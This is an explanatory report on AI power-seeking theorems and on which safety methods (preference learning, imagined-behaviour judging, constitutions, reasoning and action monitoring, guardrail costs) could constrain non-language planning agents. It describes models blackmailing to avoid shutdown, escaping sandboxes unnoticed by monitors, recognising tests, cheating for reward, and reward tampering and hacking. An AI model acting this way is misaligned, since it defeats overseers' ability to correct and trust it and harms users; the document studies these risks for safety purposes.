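The theorems are about how many reward functions favour each choice. Any four different rewards can be assigned to the three bays and to being switched off in 24 ways, and being switched off gets the highest reward in six of them. A robot that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future therefore turns right in the other 18. With 999 bays, it would turn left in one case out of a thousand. Turner and colleagues prove a general version in which, for any reward function, at least half of its rearrangements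 favour the larger set of final situations. In their Pac-Man example, most reward functions make it best to avoid the ghosts, even though most have nothing to do with the game's score.

The results apply to optimal policies in environments with finitely many situations that are fully visible to the agent. The larger set of options must also contain a copy of the smaller one. The result about final situations assumes an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward. At the other extreme, with γ = 0, the robot considers only the next square, and neither turn has an advantage. The theorem also predicts only where agents end up, not how they get there. In some environments, gaining power is an unnecessary detour under most reward functions.

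The same theory suggests that most reward functions favour leaving a vase intact at first, because breaking it removes options. But the robot whose goal was to reach its charger still broke the vase, so a claim about most reward functions may not hold for the one a designer chose.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward and that learned policies are rarely optimal. Turner later wrote *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, the essay discussed in Section 1, which criticises the assumption that a policy trained with reward will aim at reward.

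*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) tries to extend the theorems to trained agents. It considers all the goals for which the agent's behaviour in training would have been optimal. If the agent never met an off switch in training, these goals can place any value on being switched off, and most of them favour avoiding it. This answers the objection that trained goals aren't random, but only if training picks fairly evenly among the remaining goals. The agent that chose the yellow gem 89% of the time didn't pick evenly between colour and shape. A similar unknown preference might make a network more or less willing to accept shutdown than the count of goals suggests.

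David Thorstad, a philosopher, objects to what people infer from such results. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), he separates three claims: that power would help an agent achieve its goals, that the agent would pursue power, and that it would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The robot at the junction prefers a bay to being switched off, but the theorem doesn't show that it would take over the building, so the example supports only the weakest of the three claims.

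Thorstad's point about competing values applies to planners only if their objectives include such values and give them enough weight. DreamerV3's reward in Minecraft includes health, but the weight is too small to give the agent much reason to avoid injuries it can survive. An objective that penalised harm to people by a fixed amount would have the same weakness if the other rewards could grow without limit.

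Thorstad also answers Russell's example of a superintelligence that gives everyone tumours in order to test cures for cancer. He asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. That is some evidence about language models, but a planner could know the same reasons and ignore them (see Section 3). Thorstad's stronger point is that the known cases of goal misgeneralisation are far from catastrophic and often involve very simple systems.

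A planner's behaviour may also depend on how much power it could gain. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour better when agents have a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Gaining a little more power usually requires sacrifices that many goals don't justify. But an agent with complete control could bring about almost any outcome, so nearly every goal would justify large sacrifices to get it. If so, we can learn only a limited amount about agents with a large chance of such power by studying agents with little chance of it.

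### What keeps present planners harmless

MuZero is as single-minded as any agent in these arguments. It will sacrifice pieces whenever that helps it win a game of chess. This isn't a concern in chess, and Byrnes is happy for ruthless systems to play it or to design computer chips. MuZero's actions are the legal moves, its world model covers only the game, and its value estimates don't extend past the end of the game. More search would make it better at chess, but it still couldn't plan to prevent a shutdown, because nothing it predicts corresponds to a computer or a person.

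Discounting also limits how much reward an agent will give up to gain power. Suppose an agent earns 1 per move, but could spend 1,000 moves earning nothing while it gains control of something that raises its reward on every later move. With a discount factor of γ, this increases its total discounted reward only if the new reward per move is above 1/γ¹⁰⁰⁰.

| γ | Reward per move needed to justify 1,000 moves without reward |
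|---|---|
| 0.99 | about 23,000 |
| 0.999 | about 2.7 |
| 0.9999 | about 1.1 |

At γ = 0.99, almost no gain in power is worth the wait, but at γ = 0.9999 a gain of about 11% is enough. How far ahead an agent plans also depends on how long each move takes. With γ = 0.99, an agent that acts once a second plans about a minute or two ahead, while one that acts once a day plans months ahead.

Designers can also end each task after a short time, so that nothing later counts. Byrnes agrees that an agent told to improve someone's fitness over the next hour would have less reason to gain power than one with five years. But it also couldn't make long plans, which is much of the reason for building such agents. Short tasks in training don't guarantee short-term goals afterwards. An agent never trained past the first hour could learn a goal that stops there or one that continues, just as the CoinRun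 agent could have learned to reach the coin or the wall.

One reader of Byrnes's essay pointed to another possible limit. To avoid model exploitation, a planner that works in the real world has to disfavor plans whose results it can't predict well. Seizing power would normally be such a plan, because the agent has never done it. An agent that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty, like those in Section 5, might therefore rank it low. This restraint wouldn't depend on human text. But the penalty shrinks as the world model improves, and it discourages the new ideas people would want from the agent.

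All these limits depend on the agent's job. A planner meant to run a company would need to look years ahead, act in many ways and predict what people will do.

### Why Byrnes is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky

Byrnes expects such an agent to be dangerous, but in *Foom & Doom 2* he gives three reasons for thinking the problem more tractable than Yudkowsky does. The first is a difference between AI development and evolution, which Yudkowsky often uses as an analogy. Evolution selected people for having descendants, but it could only shape their drives, which then shaped what they want. Byrnes expects programmers to write an AI's drives directly, as its reward function, which removes one of the two steps at which the result can differ from the intention.

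Byrnes also thinks an agent can care about more than the final outcome. A pure consequentialist chooses plans only by the state of the world after they are finished. Someone who wants to be a good friend also cares about what happens along the way, and can use all of his intelligence to be one. Byrnes doubts that pure consequentialists would defeat all other agents, because a million fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, who was not a pure consequentialist, could probably stop anyone from building a rival AI. He takes more seriously the argument that training selects for pure pursuit of reward, and thinks this is a real danger with the usual kind of reward function, which scores only an agent's outward behaviour.

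The third reason is that humanity may be able to survive a wider range of AI goals than Yudkowsky believes. If impure motives can last, an AI wouldn't need perfect values for deciding the whole future. It could gain power and hand it to a person or an institution, which might still go badly but perhaps wouldn't lead to extinction.

A reader objected that Yudkowsky doesn't claim AIs will care only about the distant future, and that the difficulty is making other preferences last. An AI with a rule against committing murder might build a successor without the rule, while an AI that wanted more people to be alive would want its successor to want the same. Byrnes replied that some preferences about the present would also last. An AI that wants its user to have power eventually might lock the user up somewhere safe, gather power itself and hand it over later. If it wants the user to stay in control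 the whole time, it can't do that, and it has a reason to build successors that want the same thing. The reader would still call this a preference about consequences. Nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that reliably produces such a preference.

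## Which safety methods still work without language?

Developers can often recognise good behaviour even when they can't write a suitable reward function. Some safety methods rely only on this ability, and they predate chatbots. Others depend on the model understanding text, such as training it on a written constitution or reading its reasoning before it acts. A method may need language to state the aim, train the agent or inspect the result, but often the people or programs around the agent can supply that language, so the agent itself doesn't need any.

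### Learning a reward from comparisons

The human feedback in RLHF was first a method for agents without language. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used it on simulated robots and Atari games. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip they preferred. A reward network learned to predict their choices, and RL trained the agent to maximise the network's output. The predicted chance that a person prefers clip A to clip B is

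exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards that the network gives to each clip in total.

Suppose the maze robot breaks a vase in clip A and goes round it in clip B. At first the network gives A a reward of 0.8 and B 0.7, because A is quicker, and so predicts a 52% chance that the person will choose A. The person chooses B, so training lowers the reward for A and raises it for B. If further answers move the rewards to −0.2 and 0.8, the predicted chance of choosing B is 73%, and the robot is rewarded more for going round the vase, even though nobody wrote a rule about vases.

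For each of eight robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match RL on the true reward. The seven Atari games took 5,500 comparisons each, and the results were more mixed. Contractors needed three to five seconds per comparison, so a task took between 30 minutes and five hours of human time. The researchers also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips by making 900 comparisons themselves in under an hour, although they had no reward function for a backflip.

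The contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task. This helped them agree on the aim, but the agent received only their comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, the agent did better than one standard RL algorithm trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q*bert, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

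The timing of the feedback matters too. When Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless rallies. The reward network had learned only from the agent's early behaviour, so it gave poor guidance once the agent had improved.

Byrnes doubts that a reward network trained on human judgements would be enough for the agents he expects, because RL would have to build all of their behaviour (see Section 4). The backflipping robot is evidence against the broadest version of this objection, because it started with random movements and learned all its behaviour from a reward network of this kind.

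The objection is stronger for agents that can find out what their judges wrongly approve of, as the robot hand in Section 5 did. Christiano himself now has a similar worry about language models. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalising the cheating sometimes leads to cleverer cheating. A planner whose reward came from human judges would have the same incentive, though it would need to know something about people to act on it deliberately.

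### Judging behaviour before it happens

With ordinary feedback, an agent has to do something dangerous before people can rate that behaviour as bad. If the agent has a world model, people can instead judge behaviour it has only simulated. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of this method called ReQueST.

They first train a world model on recorded behaviour. A program then searches for an imagined run τ that maximises

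J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful a person's judgement of the run would be, p is the probability of the run according to the world model, and λ sets how realistic it has to be. The program uses four versions of J, which select different runs:

- runs on which several copies of the reward model disagree
- runs with the highest predicted reward
- runs with the lowest predicted reward
- runs that differ most from those already judged

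A person labels each step of these runs as good, unsafe or neutral, and the reward model learns from the labels. The cycle repeats until the person is satisfied. A planner uses the reward model in the real environment only after that.

Searching a world model for the highest predicted reward amounts to deliberately hacking the reward where it does no harm. In Coast Runners, such a search would presumably find the boat circling in the lagoon, and a person could label that behavior as bad before the agent tried it in the game.

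In one experiment, the agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. It started far from the trap in training and close to it in the final test. With ReQueST, the reward model identified every unsafe position and the agent never entered the trap. Agents that learned only from positions they had visited failed 75% of the time. The setup favoured ReQueST, because Reddy and colleagues had chosen the starting points so that ordinary training would rarely reach the trap. In addition, the labels came from a program with access to the true reward, not from people.

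Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, applied the same idea with real people and a more complicated world. The agent has a first-person view of a 3D arena and has to eat three apples without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena while trying to stay safe, and the world model learned from their recordings. Contractors then spent ten hours watching clips generated by the world model. For each clip, they drew a curve with the mouse to show how well things were going at each moment.

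| Agent | Apples eaten, out of three | Unsafe falls during training |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | about 1 | no training |
| Ordinary RL on the true reward | 3 | over 900 |
| ReQueST | about 2 | 3 to 20 times fewer than ordinary RL |

All of the falls during ReQueST's training happened because contractors made mistakes while exploring, so more careful contractors could bring the number close to zero. Most of the human effort went into the world model, and the agent's performance stopped improving after about 250 curves.

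A second version of the arena tested tampering. Two blocks stood on the floor, and the distance between them determined the reward signal. The ordinary RL agent barely did the task. It pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward permanently high. Only the ReQueST agent collected apples. Its reward came from the contractors' judgements of pictures, and the contractors had marked down any approach to a block. This is a small version of the box and camera in Section 7, except that the researchers knew in advance what tampering would look like.

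Rahtz and colleagues point out that future systems may tamper in ways that people can't recognise. Some dangers also come without warning. If a robot drops a porcelain cup from high above a stone floor, there is almost no stage between a safe grip and a broken cup that a person could give a lower score. The reward curves also favoured being close to an apple, so the best plan would have been to stand beside one forever. The researchers therefore added a programmed bonus for eating it.

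The method also relies on the world model being right about whatever matters. In the Crafter example from Section 5, the prediction left out lava that was in the real game, so a person watching it would have approved a fatal walk. People judge whether imagined outcomes are realistic in RENEW, the 2026 repair method in that section, and whether they are desirable in ReQueST. A designer would need both judgments. The agent must also produce something people can watch, which DreamerV3 does and MuZero doesn't without an added decoder.

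### Training on written principles

People can only judge the clips they see, but a written principle such as "don't deceive the people you work for" covers situations nobody has imagined, if the system knows what the words mean.

In Claude's constitution, which explains how Anthropic wants the model to behave and why, the company relies on Claude's grasp of human concepts. It expects Claude to reason with these concepts by default, given the role of human text in its training. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* contrasts language models with AlphaGo Zero, which mastered Go by playing millions of games against itself. Nobody had a clear idea of how to teach such a system human values, whereas a language model already understands a word like "harmless" well enough for developers to use it in a written principle.

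The best evidence for this kind of training comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). The researchers tested Claude models in fictional dilemmas where the models could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The models' earlier safety training had consisted almost entirely of chats without agentic tools. The researchers think that in these unfamiliar situations the model fell back on its pretraining, treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, and acted as AIs in such stories do. It behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

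The team then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training.

| Extra training | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that discuss the ethical reasons | about 3% |
| 85 million tokens of such answers | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

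In the last row, the model only advised people and never practised the behaviour in the test. The quality of the advice made most of the difference. When Claude didn't first rewrite the answers to fit the constitution, the rate was 19%. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefit of the constitution documents persisted through later RL on tasks designed to train harmlessness.

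Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of broader audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in less familiar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to hack its rewards if its training encouraged that.

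The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why* describes another experiment that illustrates what the text contributes. A team led by Chloe Li trained two copies of a model on the same preferences about cheese. Before this training, one copy had read documents that attributed the preferences to pro-American values, and the other had read documents that attributed them to affordability. The first copy then took more pro-American positions on policy, and the second came to prefer accessible art and fashion. In the team's main safety test, reading explanations before training on examples lowered the misaligned choices of one open model, Qwen3-32B, from 54% to 7%. The team did not test whether this improvement would last through RL.

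An explanation therefore helps determine how a language model extends its examples to new cases, but nobody can give MuZero one. A planner that has seen hundreds of clips of intact vases could learn to protect fragile things, expensive things or just vases, much as the agent in Section 7 learned to follow colour instead of shape. Its designers would have to guess which cases might require different actions under these goals and collect judgements about each.

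A language model could help by scoring pictures of the planner's predicted futures against a constitution, although the planner might then exploit errors in the scoring (see Section 3).

### Reading plans instead of sentences

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. In July 2025, 41 researchers from AI companies and research institutes published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which describes this text as a new but fragile opportunity for safety. Galetti (2026), in *US and China should wake up about working together on AI regulation*, explains that it is fragile because the ability to watch a model reason was a lucky by-product of training models to solve harder problems, so a change of design could remove it. The 41 researchers asked developers to consider this risk when making decisions about their models.

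The opportunity to monitor models already seems to be shrinking. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. The paper behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. According to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while earlier models were limited to problems that would take about six minutes.

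A planner without language produces no written reasoning to monitor. But AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability more broadly, as how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and any other evidence. For a planner, that other evidence includes the futures it predicts and the values it assigns them.

MuZero's predictions have one advantage over written reasoning as evidence, because its predicted rewards and values directly guide the search that selects its move, while a language model can write a plausible paragraph that had no influence on its answer. An overseer of a robot that plans this way could record these predictions, turn the predicted states into pictures with a decoder, and stop the robot if the pictures of its preferred plan show a broken vase. DreamerV3 doesn't look ahead when it acts, but an overseer could run its world model forward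 with the actor's choices and inspect the result.

The disadvantage is that the overseer learns little from a number. In the two-step example in Section 2, the plan "left, left" scored 0.81, all of it from the value estimate at the end. The overseer can see that the robot expects something good after its second move, but not what. A true statement such as "I am going to the charger" would be more useful. Training against the overseer's alarms could also make harmful plans harder to spot. If the designers penalise every plan that visibly ends in damage, RL will favour plans whose damage comes after the last predicted step.

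Monitoring actions needs no language from the agent, but it can miss a lot. In another of the institute's tests, which 凤凰网科技 also describes, models tried to escape from a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits a program's access. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. A version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards refused to try in 64% of all runs. In the weakest sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. A planner that knows nothing about computers would not attempt such an escape, but an equally capable one would also leave its overseers with a record of its actions and not its reasoning, plus whatever they could read from its predictions.

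### Can one AI supervise another?

People can't check every decision a fast agent makes, and they may not recognise clever tampering. In AI-assisted oversight, weaker AI systems that people trust help check a stronger one that they don't. The planner doesn't need language for this, but language is useful for the overseer, which has to report to people. Byrnes calls this method amplified oversight, and in *Foom & Doom 2* he gives several reasons why he thinks it won't help with the agents he expects.

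Developers need a trustworthy overseer to start with. Byrnes considers language models basically fine but not competent enough to make a huge difference. He also doesn't know how to build even a weak brain-like agent that is trustworthy. His view of language models' competence looks dated, since Christiano and Wiblin describe AI as having already automated mathematics. But they also describe models that cheat more than before, so language models may now be more capable overseers but harder to trust.

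Byrnes also thinks that supervision could corrupt the overseer. To follow what a stronger AI is considering, the overseer has to learn the same new options and concepts, and these could change its aims as they changed the stronger AI's. This seems most worrying for an overseer that keeps learning while it supervises. Developers could instead use a language model with fixed weights and start it afresh for each question. This model would not drift over months of use, but it might fail to understand an idea that the planner had worked out during that time.

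His last objection is about spot checks. Suppose an AI has spent six months working out a strategy for a new company. Every decision builds on what it learned in that time, so an overseer that sees one decision on its own can't tell whether it is sensible. Checking even 0.1% of the decisions properly would mean redoing most of the project. And if a harmful plan involves ten bad decisions, an overseer that checks one decision in a thousand at random has only a 1% chance of seeing any of them.

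Defenders reply that oversight doesn't have to work perfectly the first time. In Transformer's article, Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former safety researcher, adds that developers can fail many times and learn from it, because progress has been smooth and no new model gains a decisive advantage. On this view, each overseer only has to supervise a slightly more capable system. The overseer could also follow the company's strategy from the first day, which would take more effort than spot checks but would give it the background that Byrnes says it lacks.

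The defenders' reply applies to systems that companies test and release in versions. An agent that learns continuously may change a lot between reviews, and if it has learned to hide its aims, its overseers see no failures to learn from. I know of no experiment that would settle this for planners, because nobody has built one capable enough to need such an overseer.

### Risks that depend on text

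Some dangers also come from text, so a planner that never learned from text starts without them. These include emergent misalignment and the ability to recognise a safety test, which would help a system hide its aims in the way Section 7 describes.

Language models have become good at recognising tests. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests by the UK institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified 80% of evaluations, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed that it knew in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Anthropic also looks for signs of this awareness inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test internally and to let that affect a choice, compared with 32% for Claude Opus 5. The post criticises Anthropic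 for saying little about whether this makes the model behave better or worse.

A language model can learn about safety tests by reading about them, so Kutasov and colleagues mostly experimented on models whose pretraining ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario. MuZero can't read about its tests, and its world model doesn't represent anyone who might be running them.

An agent can learn to behave differently under supervision without having a concept of a test. Suppose the maze robot's penalty for breaking the vase applies only when a supervisor is present, and the supervisor always switches on a lamp. The robot will learn to spare the vase only when the lamp is on, so it will pass every supervised test.

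Christiano and Wiblin list persuasion among the advantages that AI systems could have over people. Persuading someone with an argument takes language, but the robot hand showed that a system can mislead people without it. A planner could learn how people react from video, or from working among them, and then predict what makes them approve, object or try to shut it down. As Byrnes's observer in the ice-cream queue illustrates, it could learn all this without coming to care about anyone. Its developers would then have a system that can manipulate its supervisors but produces no written reasoning for them to read and can't understand a constitution.

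| Method | Where it needs language | Does it work for a planner without language? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning a reward from comparisons | instructions to the human judges | yes, while people can recognise bad behaviour | 700 comparisons per robot task and 5,500 per Atari game |
| Judging imagined behaviour (ReQueST) | instructions to the human judges | yes, if the world model is accurate and produces pictures | 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe acts in a 3D arena |
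| Penalty for leaving a trusted policy | nowhere | yes, if a tolerable policy exists | better results than the trusted policy in four simulated tasks (Section 4) |
| Constitution and character training | the aim and the training | no, except through a separate judge | blackmail down from 65% to 19%, but only in models trained on text |
| Reading written reasoning | the inspection | no; predicted futures and values are a partial substitute | the substitute follows from how planners work, but lacks a comparable test |
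| Monitoring actions | nowhere in the agent | yes, with gaps | 45% of one language model's attempted escapes went unnoticed |
| Reading internal representations | labels for the concepts | partly | chess concepts and Sokoban plans (Section 6) |
| AI-assisted oversight | the overseer's reports | unknown | arguments on both sides, no test on a capable planner |
| Safety tests before release | nowhere in the agent | yes, until the agent learns to detect supervision | Claude Opus 4.6 identified 80% of evaluations; MuZero has no means of reading about them |

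## Can a planner's objectives be designed to make it safe?

Most methods in Section 8 correct an agent from outside, by judging its behaviour or monitoring its plans. With a planner, designers can also write safety into the objective it uses to choose actions. Yann LeCun, a co-author of V-JEPA 2, considers this a reason to prefer planners to language models.

A planner with a safety term in its objective applies that term to every plan it considers, including plans for situations absent from training. Its designers can read the term and test it separately, and if someone discovers a new hazard, they can add another term without retraining the world model. A chatbot trained to refuse dangerous requests only tends to refuse them, and users can sometimes get round this with an odd prompt. In a 2025 talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun asked for systems that are "controllable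 and safe by design", unlike language models, whose safety comes from fine-tuning.

### LeCun's guardrails

The agent that LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes tries to minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward. The cost of a situation s is

C(s) = IC(s) + TC(s)

The intrinsic cost (IC) is a fixed function, unchanged by training, that measures immediate discomfort, such as a low battery or an overloaded joint. The trainable critic (TC) learns to predict future intrinsic costs, so it acts as a value function. Each is a weighted sum of separate terms, and another module, the configurator, adjusts the weights to suit the task.

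Much like V-JEPA 2-AC, the agent searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest total predicted cost, carries out the first action and plans again.

*Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024) divides the objective into a task cost and guardrail costs. The guardrail costs are fixed safety terms that apply to every situation the planner predicts along the way.

Suppose a robot has to carry a kettle of hot water across a kitchen, and it chooses the route with the lowest total penalty. The straight route takes four steps, one of them close to a child, while the route round the table takes seven. Each step adds 1 to the penalty, and a guardrail adds 10 for each predicted situation in which hot water is near a person. Both routes end in the same place, so a guardrail that checked only the final situation would make no difference, and the robot would take the straight route. If the guardrail checks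 every predicted situation along the way, the straight route's penalty is 14 and the longer route's is 7, so the robot goes round the table.

The robot may be unsure where the child will be. LeCun suggests it could plan for either the average or the worst case. If the child has a 5% chance of walking into the straight route, that route has an average cost of 4.5 and a worst-case cost of 14. Planning for the worst case protects the child, but a child could walk into almost any route, so a robot that planned this way might never move the kettle.

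LeCun's argument that errors accumulate in language models is less convincing. He argues that if each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With e at 0.1%, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct only 37% of the time. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that the model can never correct one. Language models now check their own working and write long correct proofs, so these assumptions don't hold. LeCun's better argument is that a guardrail acts on each plan while the planner is choosing between them.

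That argument holds only while the agent is planning. LeCun expects the agent to train a policy on the results of its planning and then use the policy for routine tasks, without consulting the world model or the cost. When the robot carries the kettle using this policy, no guardrail checks its route, and its caution is a learned tendency, like a chatbot's.

Designers would have to fix the weights of the guardrails as well as the terms. If the configurator reduced the guardrail's weight to a fifth to help the robot concentrate on its task, the straight route would cost 6 and the robot would pass the child.

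The guardrail must also recognise a child in the world model's prediction, which is an array of numbers. In *Real World. Real Intelligence*, AMI Labs, the company where LeCun now works, promises planning "subject to safety guardrails" with world models that ignore unpredictable details. A toddler's next movement is hard to predict, so such a model might ignore it, even though this guardrail depends on it.

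### A limit instead of a price

In LeCun's sum, a guardrail is one cost added to the others, so a large enough task cost can outweigh it. If each step of delay added 5 to the kettle robot's total instead of 1, the straight route would total 30 and the detour 35, so the robot would take the straight route past the child. A designer can prevent this by setting a limit on the safety cost that the planner may not exceed, however much doing so would reduce the other costs.

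*SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) adds such limits to DreamerV3. Its world model learns to predict both a reward and a safety cost for each step. In one version, the agent samples many action sequences before it moves and predicts the total reward and cost of each. If enough sequences stay within a cost budget, it chooses among those by reward. Otherwise, it looks for the sequences with the lowest cost.

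Suppose the budget is 1 and the agent has three plans.

| Plan | Predicted reward | Predicted safety cost | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive through the hazards | 12 | 5 | no |
| Cut one corner | 8 | 1 | yes |
| Stay well clear | 3 | 0 | yes |

The agent cuts one corner, and would still do so if the reward for driving through the hazards rose to 1,000. Another version of SafeDreamer trains the actor to maximise reward − λ × cost, and raises λ while the average cost exceeds the budget. In this example, the agent stops preferring to drive through the hazards once λ passes 1.

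In tests, SafeDreamer controlled simulated robots that had to complete tasks such as reaching a goal without touching hazards. The trained agents committed almost no safety violations, even with only camera images as input. This is good evidence that a world-model planner can stay within a safety limit without learning from human text.

But the simulator reported the true safety cost at every step, and the agent learned to predict that cost partly by running into hazards. In a real kitchen, no program reports when the robot harms someone, and people wouldn't want the robot to learn by harming them. The limit applies to predicted costs, so a wrong world model can make a dangerous plan appear to be within the limit (see Section 5).

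### What would a guardrail measure?

For the harder cases, LeCun suggests social drives. The robot could find it pleasant when people nearby are happy or praise it, and unpleasant when they are in pain. Crest Africa reports that he later named "submission to humans" and "empathy" as essential safeguards. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* also lists breaking hard-coded rules of behaviour as a possible source of discomfort for the agent.

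In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2023) first objects to the robot's ordinary drives. An agent that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can stop it from recharging. A curious agent has a reason to escape from people who give it dull work. Removing these drives wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and even a wish to design a better solar cell gives it reasons to seek control. Treating the agent well wouldn't be enough either. Byrnes points out that sociopaths also feel hunger and pain, but don't become kind when people treat them well.

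LeCun describes the social drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes guesses how a programmer might build them. People watch video from the robot's camera and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions:

- Is the robot interacting with people?
- Are people nearby happy?
- Is the robot in human company?
- Is someone praising it?
- Is someone in pain?

A network learns to predict the ratings. The programmers then freeze the network and make it part of the intrinsic cost, where the first four ratings lower the cost and the last raises it.

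With equal weights, a family breakfast might score 10 + 6 + 10 + 2 − 1 = 27. Byrnes imagines people strapped to beds on a heroin drip, who keep thanking the robot for leaving it on, which could score 10 + 10 + 10 + 10 − 1 = 39. He sees no strong reason to expect that the robot wouldn't do something like this, though he doesn't claim that it necessarily would, since people don't all seek heroin either.

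The frozen scorer and the critic that predicts its scores both have to evaluate situations unlike those in their training. The planner makes this harder by searching for situations that they rate highly. In another of Byrnes's examples, a robot finds that films of happy people raise its score. It starts making its own films and discovers that a certain strange texture raises the score further. LeCun wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable so that the agent doesn't drift towards bad behaviour, but freezing the scorer also preserves its mistakes.

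One reader partly defended LeCun. He thought it could be useful for an agent to feel torn between its own needs and other people's, as humans do, and proposed a monitor that tracks which drives are behind each plan. Saving power might normally determine how a robot moves its arm, while people's happiness determines its plan for the day. If saving power suddenly dominated the plan for the day, the monitor would make the robot reconsider it.

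This monitor might well catch a robot that neglects people to protect its battery, but it would probably miss the heroin plan, which scores well on the drives the monitor is meant to favour. The reader admitted that the monitor could fail, and that a robot able to tamper with itself could also change its "immutable" cost. He added that RLHF isn't provably safe either.

The reader also suggested training parts of the critic to judge whether a plan shows a good grasp of ethics, psychology and science, though people disagree about these subjects. Byrnes replied that even if only one person's opinions counted, he would have no idea what code to write.

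### Judges that have read human text

A designer could avoid writing that code by using a model that has already learned from human text. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde et al., 2023) used CLIP, a network trained to match images with their captions, to reward a simulated humanoid robot according to how closely each picture of it matched a sentence describing the task. With one sentence per task, the robot learned to kneel, do the splits and sit in the lotus position. Larger versions of CLIP produced more accurate rewards.

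The robot itself didn't need to understand the sentence, so a designer could give a guardrail such as "a person is being hurt" even to a planner that has no language.

But a picture can resemble a description that is false. A picture of a robot holding up a poster of someone kneeling might score fairly high on "kneeling", and no single frame shows whether a person agreed to what is happening. A planner would also search for pictures that the judge overrates, as Byrnes's film-making robot did, and nobody yet knows how to make a judge reliable under that kind of search.

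### Rewards that adapt to the user

David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL, raise a different problem with human-like judges in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that a judge that scores plans before anyone has tried them can't reward good ideas that people underrate, which limits what an agent can learn. They want agents to learn from "grounded" rewards, which measure what actually happens. For example, someone who has eaten a cake can judge it better than an expert who has only read the recipe.

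No single measurement would make an agent useful for every purpose, so "Welcome to the Era of Experience" proposes a reward network that takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a number. The network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The agent's world model could predict how recommending a gym or a health podcast would change the user's heart rate and sleep, and the agent would choose the recommendation with the higher predicted reward.

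Suppose the reward for a day of the fitness plan is

steps/10,000 + hours of sleep/8 + (70 − resting heart rate)/10

The steps come from a pedometer and the other figures from a wristband. 

In his reply to this proposal, Byrnes describes several bad ways to satisfy such a reward. The table uses invented figures to compare them with a sensible plan. In the last column, the designer has capped the reward at 10,000 steps and eight hours of sleep.

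| Plan | Steps | Sleep (hours) | Resting heart rate | Reward | Reward with caps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a gym | 8,000 | 7 | 66 | 2.08 | 2.08 |
| Attach the pedometer to a paint shaker | 60,000 | 7 | 70 | 6.88 | 1.88 |
| Drug the user to sleep | 1,000 | 14 | 64 | 2.45 | 1.70 |
| Force the user to exercise | 35,000 | 8 | 52 | 6.30 | 3.80 |

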